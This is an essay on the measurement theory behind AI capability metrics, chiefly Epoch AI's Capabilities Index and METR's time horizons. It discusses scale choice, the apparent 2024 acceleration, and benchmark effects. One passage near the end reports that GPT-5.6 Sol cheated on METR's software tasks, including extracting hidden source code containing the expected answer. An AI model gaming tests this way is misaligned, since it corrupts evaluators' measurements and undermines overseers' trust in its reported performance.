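| Model | C | Time horizon from the map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 181 minutes |
| o1-mini's position between the other two | 53% | 15% |

Both columns put the three models in the same order, but o1-mini is about halfway in one and about a seventh of the way in the other. The benchmark scores can't show which is right. Write H for a model's horizon under the map, and H_D for the number that the map gives when a benchmark's difficulty replaces C. The formula for scores then becomes

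score = 1 / (1 + (H_D / H)^(α/3.69)),

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. The only difference is that scores now depend on the ratio of a model's number to a benchmark's, where before they depended on the difference. Arena's ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths are related in the same way.

A supporter of the index could reply that differences are simpler to work with, as additive numbers are for weight, while a supporter of time horizons could reply that minutes have a meaning outside the benchmarks. Neither reply is evidence of how far apart the three models are in capability, so someone would have to justify one of the scales before "halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5" could be a fact about the models.

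### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress among frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out. They fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, whose date they estimated from the data as April 2024. The record rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 units a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.95.

On synthetic data with moderate noise, the procedure detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period observed. So even if the procedure detected every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). The historical data fell just short of the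 researchers' threshold ratio of 2. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Changing the zero and unit does not change the ratio, but other increasing functions can. The next table applies four scales to the year before and the year after the break, assuming that the break is real and that the record stood at 1.70 when it occurred.

| Scale | Gain in the year before | Gain in the year after | Ratio |
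|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.96 |
| 25C + 85 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 1.96 |
| exp(3.69C − 4.58) | 4.0 | 63.7 | 16 |
| −e^(−1.34C) | 0.062 | 0.062 | 1.0 |

The rounded slopes give 1.96 instead of 1.95. Measured in minutes of time horizon, progress in the second year was 16 times that in the first. On the last scale, which keeps the models in the same order, progress was the same in both years.

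A sudden break is harder to remove by rescaling than these yearly totals suggest. A smooth rescaling multiplies the speed just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio remains 1.96 on all four scales. On the last scale, progress nearly doubles in speed in April 2024 and then slows. To remove the break, a rescaling would need a sharp bend at exactly the level the record had reached that month. However, it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual curve with only a few dozen noisy results, and a smooth rescaling can straighten a gradual curve.

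Epoch AI's later estimates are similar. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90 per cent, again in April 2024. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates a rate of about 8 points a year before the acceleration and 15 after. It uses data going back to December 2021, though Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Adding earlier data also lowered the ratio in Ho and colleagues' analysis, to about 1.7. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this training, the figure was 6 points a year.

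According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index in November 2026. Epoch also gave them and four other models some of its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results are compatible because a ranking doesn't show how far the leading models are from being able to do a particular job.

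Forecasts also depend on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the record rose by 0.55 units a year over the whole period. If it rises by another 0.55 from GPT-5's 2.65, the map gives a time horizon of about 23 hours a year later. Assuming instead that the horizon gains as many minutes as it did in the previous year gives a forecast of under 6 hours. A forecaster can prefer the first method without assuming equal intervals of capability, simply because straight lines in C have predicted later results better than straight lines in minutes. Anyone can check this against new models.

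### Whether the logistic curve matters

The equal intervals of the index come from the logistic curve, so it matters whether another link function would fit as well. Ho and colleagues tried a "clipped linear" function, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent and is flat on either side. On scores held back from the fit, the logistic curve had an R² of 0.8641 and the clipped line 0.8683. (An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.) AIC and BIC, two criteria for choosing between models, slightly favoured the logistic curve. The scores therefore give no clear reason to prefer either function.

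On a single benchmark, which step was larger can depend on which of the two curves is used. Suppose three successive models score 50, 80 and 95 per cent on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1.

| Link function | First step | Second step | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| Clipped linear | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Combining benchmarks reduces this disagreement. If the last two models score 40 and 65 per cent on a harder benchmark, the step between them falls where the logistic curve is close to straight, and the two link functions nearly agree. With many overlapping benchmarks, most of the progress over several years falls in the middle of some benchmark's range. The order of the models and the general trend should therefore look much the same with either curve, and the speed-up would probably still appear. Ho and colleagues compared how well the two curves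 predict scores, which does not test this directly.

The index values also correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so most charts would look similar if ranks replaced the values. This correlation is weak support for equal intervals, as was the high correlation in Perline and colleagues' prisoner data.

Epoch calculates its uncertainty ranges on the assumption that the logistic curve is correct. In its September 2026 figures, o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which is 15 to 40 per cent of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A different curve could move the whole interval. Since November 2026 Epoch has used a Bayesian method that gives each model a distribution of plausible values, but it still uses the logistic curve. The two reference models have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes their values by definition.

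### Whether all benchmarks share one curve

A more serious objection is that the formula can shift the curve (through D) and stretch it (through α) for each benchmark, but never change its shape. Whether the test consists of chess puzzles, science questions or long programming tasks, a rise from 22 to 37 per cent must represent nearly the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 94 per cent. There is no obvious reason why tests with such different contents should all behave this way.

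If the assumption holds and three models take two benchmarks, the ratio of the log-odds gap between the first and second models to the gap between the second and third should be the same on both benchmarks. Scores are too noisy for one such comparison to settle much, but many comparisons could show whether the ratios differ systematically. If they do, and the shape of the curve is allowed to vary freely between benchmarks, the index becomes something like Mokken's model, in which the scores support only an order.

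Comparing steps measured on different benchmarks also requires the benchmarks' curves to share one shape. Suppose an old benchmark separates models P and Q but gives Q and a newer model R nearly full marks. On a new benchmark, P scores close to zero, Q scores 12 per cent and R scores 50 per cent. Only the new benchmark can be used to compare the step from P to Q with the step from Q to R, and the result depends on how close P's score is to zero.

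| P's score on the new benchmark | Step from Q to R ÷ step from P to Q |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 2% | 1.05 |
| 4% | 1.68 |

A difference of three percentage points in P's score determines whether progress appears to have slowed or sped up. A few lucky guesses could add that much, and so could a curve slightly flatter than the logistic one near the bottom. The real fit uses scores from many models and benchmarks, so no single score has so much influence. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that most scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve, and that the fit therefore probably overestimates their difficulty. Epoch now includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

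Scores near the top of a benchmark's range give less precise estimates of the index. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would imply an index value of about 162, to within a point. A score of 95 per cent would imply about 176, give or take 4.

### Benchmarks chosen to separate the newest models

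Designers build benchmarks to distinguish current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Around the time reasoning models appeared, designers released many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills those models were trained for. In the fitted index, benchmarks released since 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The factor is about 2 without the penalty that Ho and colleagues put on large values to keep the fit stable.

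A benchmark's high discrimination doesn't bias the index by itself, because the fit divides differences in log odds by the discrimination, α. If two models differ by 3 in log odds on a benchmark with α = 1.5, the fit puts them 2 units apart. But if the fit wrongly estimates α as 1, it puts them 3 units apart and overstates the progress between them by half. Distinguishing more discriminating benchmarks from faster progress depends on the assumption of a shared curve, and the effect of the penalty shows that the result also depends on the fit's settings. If the fit underestimated the discrimination of the newer benchmarks, steady progress could look like the acceleration of 2024.

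Ho and colleagues' checks address parts of this objection. They refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random selection of benchmarks. The median speed of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But random selection keeps roughly the same mixture of old and new benchmarks, and the check concerns the average speed, not how the speed changed. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported with benchmarks the companies had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress and could be due to chance. This suggests that companies have not greatly inflated the index by training for particular tests. It doesn't show how benchmark designers' choices have affected the index, because both groups consisted of benchmarks from 2024 or later.

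Researchers could test in three further ways whether the measurement produced the speed-up. They could refit the index with several different curves, score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it, or let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before and after the benchmark. The speed-up would probably survive the first test, for the reason already given, and might weaken a little under the second. If it disappeared under any of the three, that would be strong evidence that the measurement had produced it. Survival would be weaker evidence that the speed-up is real, because the first test still assumes one shape for all benchmarks, and the second discards many of the scores that separate recent models and so could miss a real difference.

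### Agreement with other measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested for acceleration in four measures by fitting eight kinds of trend to each and checking how well each trend predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index made only from mathematics benchmarks. The best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, starting with a jump and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so the paper could not settle on a growth rate.

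The fourth measure, based on version 2 of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not recently trained models for. It adds that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. But this is also the only one of the four measures that uses a single benchmark throughout, so one would expect it to show no acceleration if joining old benchmarks to newer and sharper ones had produced the acceleration in the others.

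The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. The mathematics index shares some benchmarks with the main index, and METR's suite joins very short tasks to longer ones, so it may have a similar fault at the join. They also agree only roughly. If the index and the logarithm of the time horizon differed only in zero and unit, they would accelerate by the same ratio at the same time. Epoch found that the index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024 and the time horizon by 40 per cent in October 2024. Noise could account for the difference. The two accelerations are reasonable evidence that something changed in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence for any particular ratio. Epoch notes that companies can check answers automatically in those two fields and have concentrated their training there.

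### "Claudiness" and other dimensions

The index is based on the assumption that one number describes each model, which Ho and colleagues call false but useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81. But some of the errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

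Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who used principal components to find the few combinations of scores that best summarise the differences between models. The first was close to the index. He called the second "Claudiness", because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

Adding a second skill affects comparisons of the steps between models, even if each skill is measured on a scale with equal intervals. Suppose three successive models have abilities of 1, 2 and 2.5 in mathematics, and 1, 1.5 and 3 in coding.

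| Weight on coding | Combined ability | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1, 1.9, 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1, 1.75, 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Each model is better than the last at both skills, so changing the weights doesn't change their order, but it can change whether progress appears to have slowed or sped up. In the index, the weights depend partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any model's answers. If the hardest benchmarks mostly test coding and reasoning, the index gives these skills more weight at the top of its range than at the bottom. One could argue that advanced capability does consist more of reasoning, but the scores can't confirm this because it is a view about what "capability" should mean.

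In partial response, Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It puts them on the same scale as the general index, so a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160.

The case for several dimensions is stronger when people take the same tests as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single index cannot rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. A 2026 version of the index therefore scores AI models and groups of people together on four skills: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the question-answering of older benchmarks.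 It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did.

Extra axes also bring extra freedom. With two skills, a score depends on a sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities and a₁ and a₂ are how much the benchmark draws on each. But

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ = a₁(θ₁ + θ₂) + (a₂ − a₁)θ₂,

so θ₁ + θ₂ could serve as the first ability without changing any prediction. For the three models in the last table, the steps in θ₁ are 1 and 0.5, while the steps in θ₁ + θ₂ are 1.5 and 2. A slowdown on one choice of axis is a speed-up on the other. The four-skill version limits this freedom by requiring every benchmark to draw on each skill by a positive amount. A benchmark that drew almost entirely on the first skill would then rule out the change, because a₂ − a₁ would be negative.

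That requirement was not enough in practice. Only 6 per cent of the table had scores, and repeated fits produced different axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the one before. The axes were then consistent across all ten fits, but four fits placed the groups of people differently from the other six. This shifted the dates when AI was forecast to overtake those groups by between a few months and several years.

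## METR's time horizon

A capability index with an arbitrary zero can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. METR's time horizon seems better suited to such claims because METR measures it in minutes of human work, and two hours is twice as long as one hour in any unit. Charts of horizons doubling every few months are now some of the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. A model whose horizon has doubled can do longer tasks, but we need a further argument to show that it is twice as capable.

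### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

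METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve it fits to these results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The log odds of success are β(ln h − ln t), so the formula has the same logistic form as Epoch's, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty.

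Epoch estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people took to do the tasks. The spacing of METR's scale therefore comes from measured times instead of the logistic curve. With enough tasks of every length, METR could find the length at which a model succeeds half the time by counting successes. But it has only 228 tasks, few of them long, so it needs a curve to estimate that length.

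The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Setting the rate to 80 per cent and solving for t gives

80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6. On METR's first set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

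METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. On the page where it publishes its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also says that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Time has a ratio scale because one can join durations end to end. Joining two one-hour tasks doesn't make a task of two-hour difficulty, so measuring difficulty in human time doesn't automatically give it a ratio scale.

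Tasks of similar length also differ in difficulty. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times when the scale changes

Suppose a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months. After m months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(m/T).

Converting h from minutes to hours divides h₀ by 60 and does not change T. Raising h to a positive power k gives h₀^k × 2^(km/T), which is still exponential but doubles every T/k months. Taking the logarithm gives log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + m/T, which rises in a straight line. The next table shows these changes for a horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

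| Quantity | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours, h | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | doubles every 4 months |
| Horizon in minutes | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | doubles every 4 months |
| h² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | doubles every 2 months |
| √h | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | doubles every 8 months |
| log₂ h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | rises by 1 every 4 months |
| Success rate on a four-hour task, if β = 1 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | levels off near 100% |

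All six rows describe the same results and put the four dates in the same order. "The horizon doubles every four months" is meaningful because horizons are measured on a ratio scale. "Capability doubles every four months" is true only if capability is proportional to the horizon. The weaker claim that capability grows exponentially would be true if capability were proportional to any positive power of the horizon, but not if it were proportional to the horizon's logarithm.

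An interval scale for capability would not be enough to establish a doubling time either. Adding 10 to the hours in the first row gives 11, 12, 14 and 18, which have no constant doubling time. The gains are still 1, 2 and 4, so on an interval scale one could meaningfully claim that each period's gain was twice the last.

Timing different people could raise every horizon to a power. If METR hired people who took half as long on every task, all the horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The effect would be different if familiarity with a project saved proportionally more time on longer tasks. METR's contractors are new to each project, and METR thinks they probably take longer than professionals who do equivalent work in their own jobs. Suppose a task that takes a contractor t minutes takes one of these professionals t^0.8 minutes. If METR timed the professionals instead,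 a horizon of 719 minutes would become 193 minutes and a doubling time of four months would become five, even though the AI models had passed and failed the same tasks.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

METR's March note gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes). METR (2026) had estimated 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January, when it released a larger task set called Time Horizon 1.1. It then corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, which lowered the Opus 4.5 estimate to about 293 minutes.

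| Unit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Step between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 719 | 426 |
| Doublings from one minute | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

The step from Opus 4.5 to the next version was larger in minutes than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but in doublings it was about a sixth of the progress from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5. The January value of 320 minutes would give a step of 399 minutes, or 1.2 doublings, so the contrast doesn't depend on the correction.

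The total number of doublings depends on the starting point. Opus 4.5 is 8.2 doublings above a horizon of one minute, but 14.1 above a horizon of one second. Because a logarithmic scale has no lowest value, "everything before" has no definite size on it. Opus 4.6 is not unusual in this comparison, since any quantity that doubles gains as much as it had gained from zero until then. Anyone who thinks capability is proportional to minutes must therefore accept that AI has repeatedly gained more capability in a few months than in its whole earlier history.

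### The case for the logarithm

One argument for counting doublings is that human completion times vary by multiplication. In its March note, METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that a model in which each person's time is the true length times a random factor fitted reasonably well. About 80 per cent of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. Psychologists often use a similar model for response times, in which

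ln(time) = difficulty − ability.

One extra unit of ability then divides a person's time on every task by about 2.7, and one extra unit of difficulty multiplies everyone's time by the same factor. On this view, equal steps in an AI model's capability should multiply its horizon by equal factors. This view also explains how METR's engineers could be about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code without being ten times as capable.

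But this model can be rewritten with ratios, just as Arena's ratings can be rewritten as strengths. If D = e^difficulty and A = e^ability, then time = D/A, and the engineers do have ten times as much A as the contractors. Multiplicative variation is evidence that a faster person is faster by about the same factor on every task, but it isn't evidence that the logarithm of that factor measures ability.

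A second argument comes from raw scores, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. This share rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the model's horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that horizons may therefore add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy. However, the straight line depends on which tasks METR chose. Suppose a model passes every task up to its horizon and fails all longer ones. On ten tasks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 minutes, it completes one more task each time its horizon doubles. If there were instead 512 tasks of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 512 minutes, it would complete one more with each extra minute. METR's tasks are spread more evenly across doublings than across minutes, so raw scores follow the logarithm of the horizon.

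Perhaps the most persuasive reason to measure progress in doublings rather than hours is the step to Opus 4.6. In hours, it was larger than all earlier progress combined, yet few people thought that the new version of Claude was a bigger advance than everything before it in the history of AI. That is a judgement about what "capability" means, and people could be wrong to trust it. People judge loudness roughly by ratios of sound intensity, and they may judge capability in the same way.

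### The case for minutes

Employers pay for labour by time, so the cost of a task is roughly proportional to its length. A company that can give an AI model a 12-hour job instead of a 5-hour one saves 2.4 times as much in wages. Minutes therefore have a use outside the test, like kilograms in Hand's trial of diets for calves.

The value of a longer horizon depends on how much companies spend on jobs of each length. If they spend as much on jobs of one to two hours as on jobs of two to four, and the same again on jobs of four to eight, each doubling of the horizon opens up the same amount of paid work, and value grows with the logarithm of the horizon. If they spend the same amount on each additional minute of job length, value grows in proportion to the horizon itself. METR's tasks don't show how this spending is distributed.

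METR's tasks also differ from most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. In its studies of software engineers, AI tools first slowed work by about 20 per cent and later, with many caveats, sped it up by about 20 per cent. Horizons rose from about one hour to five over the same period, but that rise would not have predicted the change in working speed, whether measured in minutes or in doublings.

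A forecaster can use horizons without settling the dispute, as with Epoch's index. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, so it is reasonable to forecast the length of software tasks that models will complete.

### Horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

If every model had the same slope β, the 80 per cent horizon would be the same fraction of the 50 per cent horizon for each model, and both would double at the same rate. If the slopes differ, which of two models has the longer horizon can depend on the success rate. For example, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has a longer 80 per cent horizon, at 30 minutes.

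METR reports very similar trends at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. In its March comparison of curves, a version with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other, including the one METR uses. Both findings suggest that the choice of success rate has little effect on the doubling time for METR's tasks.

Results from real work suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. One can draw METR's curve through the two rates for each month by treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

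| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 per cent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's recent trend, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew, because the slope of the curve became shallower. Two success rates are too few to test whether the curve is right, and the 80 per cent figures depend on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Anyone reporting a doubling time for horizons therefore has to specify both the tasks and the success rate.

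### Tasks, curves and human times

Expanding its set of tasks changed METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR didn't retest the earliest models on the new tasks.

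The new tasks changed the ratios between models' horizons as well as the unit. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones. For a later version of GPT-4, the ratio to the first version fell from 1.6 to 1.03. Multiplying every horizon by a constant would leave both ratios unchanged, and raising every horizon to the same power would increase both or reduce both. Chance could explain some of this, since METR's uncertainty ranges are wide, but METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

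Individual estimates are less certain for the strongest models. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. That range accounts for METR's choice of tasks and chance in the results, but not for its choice of curve or errors in the human completion times. METR tested some of these omitted factors in its March note.

| How METR estimates Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon | Result |
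|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because giving the model more successes lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it cross 50 per cent at a longer task. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

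The adjustment for human times matters because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in January. About 80 per cent of its estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of models that complete those tasks. METR is very unsure how large this effect is, but estimates that correcting for it would probably reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent.

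Opus 4.6's horizon is lower on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a few public machine-learning research tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at about 293 minutes, the step to Opus 4.6 would shrink from 426 minutes to 138 and would no longer be larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon.

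The long trend is much less sensitive to the choice of tasks. The first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.7 doublings longer by the standard figure, or one doubling every 4.6 months, and 6.9 doublings longer on private tasks, or one every 5.0 months. An error of 40 per cent in the last horizon is therefore small compared with three years of growth, though large compared with the gain from one new release.

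### Whether the join between task sets made the 2024 bend

METR's horizons, like Epoch's index, seem to have risen faster since 2024. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks (SWAA), 157 mostly longer ones (HCAST) and five research tasks (RE-Bench). If the longer tasks discriminate more sharply between models, the shift from short to longer tasks could make steady progress look like an acceleration. There is some reason to expect this, because a longer task may require many correct steps in a row, which would have the same effect as exact-match scoring of long answers.

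To see how the bend could arise, suppose there are only two kinds of task, lasting 1 minute and 64 minutes, and a model's log odds of success rise half as steeply with ability on the short tasks as on the long ones. METR fits a curve with one slope for each model, so it must treat both kinds as equally discriminating.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
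| True horizon in minutes | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Horizon from the fitted curve | 1 | 2.3 | 8 | 64 |

The true horizon quadruples each time, but the fitted horizon grows by factors of 2.3, 3.5 and 8. Someone who saw only the fitted values would conclude that progress was accelerating.

Some of METR's results fit this explanation. The share of tasks that models complete began to rise faster once it reached about 25 per cent, close to where the short tasks end. A difference in discrimination would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon falls when METR counts all the short tasks as successes, since the curve can then follow the sharper slope of the longer tasks. In the original paper, fitting only the HCAST tasks gave a steeper trend.

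However, METR found that dropping the short tasks changed horizons by less than 10 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that the horizon's growth rate rose by 40 per cent in October 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that December, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes, which is 4.2 doublings longer. At the slower rate there would have been only 3.0 doublings, and Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 315 minutes. That difference is much larger than 10 per cent. The join could still have affected weaker models more and so flattened the trend before October 2024, but on this evidence it more likely exaggerated the acceleration than created all of it.

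A researcher could test this by giving each task its own discrimination parameter, a change METR lists as not yet tried. If the bend disappeared, the join would probably be the cause.

### At the edge of the suite

By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models accurately. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The lower bound is enough to rank Mythos Preview above Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon is 12 hours, but not to measure the difference between them.

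METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. The range covers about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Measuring the horizon in minutes gives it a true zero but does not determine which attempts should count as successes.

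*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model can complete a 12-hour programming task but fails a one-hour judgement task, adding more such judgement tasks would lower its time horizon even though the model had not changed.

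## Demand levels tied to human performance

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, but that doesn't show what makes the task hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each task's demands on 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge. They want a model's ability score not to depend on which other models researchers test, unlike the capability scores in Epoch's index, which come from fitting many models' results together.

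### Rating tasks and models

Each dimension has a rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and three example tasks per level. Eleven dimensions are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two, how unusual a task is and how much time it takes, can make a task harder without requiring more of any ability. A story about a character with a false belief might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

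GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. As a check, five of the researchers rated 900 of the questions, with three raters per question, and discussed any large disagreements. On an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement, the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the ratings they settled on. This agreement shows that the ratings are reproducible, though all the human raters were already familiar with the project. As with harm rubrics, agreement doesn't show that the levels are equally spaced.

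Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To measure a model's ability on one dimension, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in knowledge of natural science was 4.3, based on 3,785 questions.

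The mix of questions has little effect on a model's ability score. Llama answered 62 per cent of the test questions correctly. If the test included each level-5 question 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

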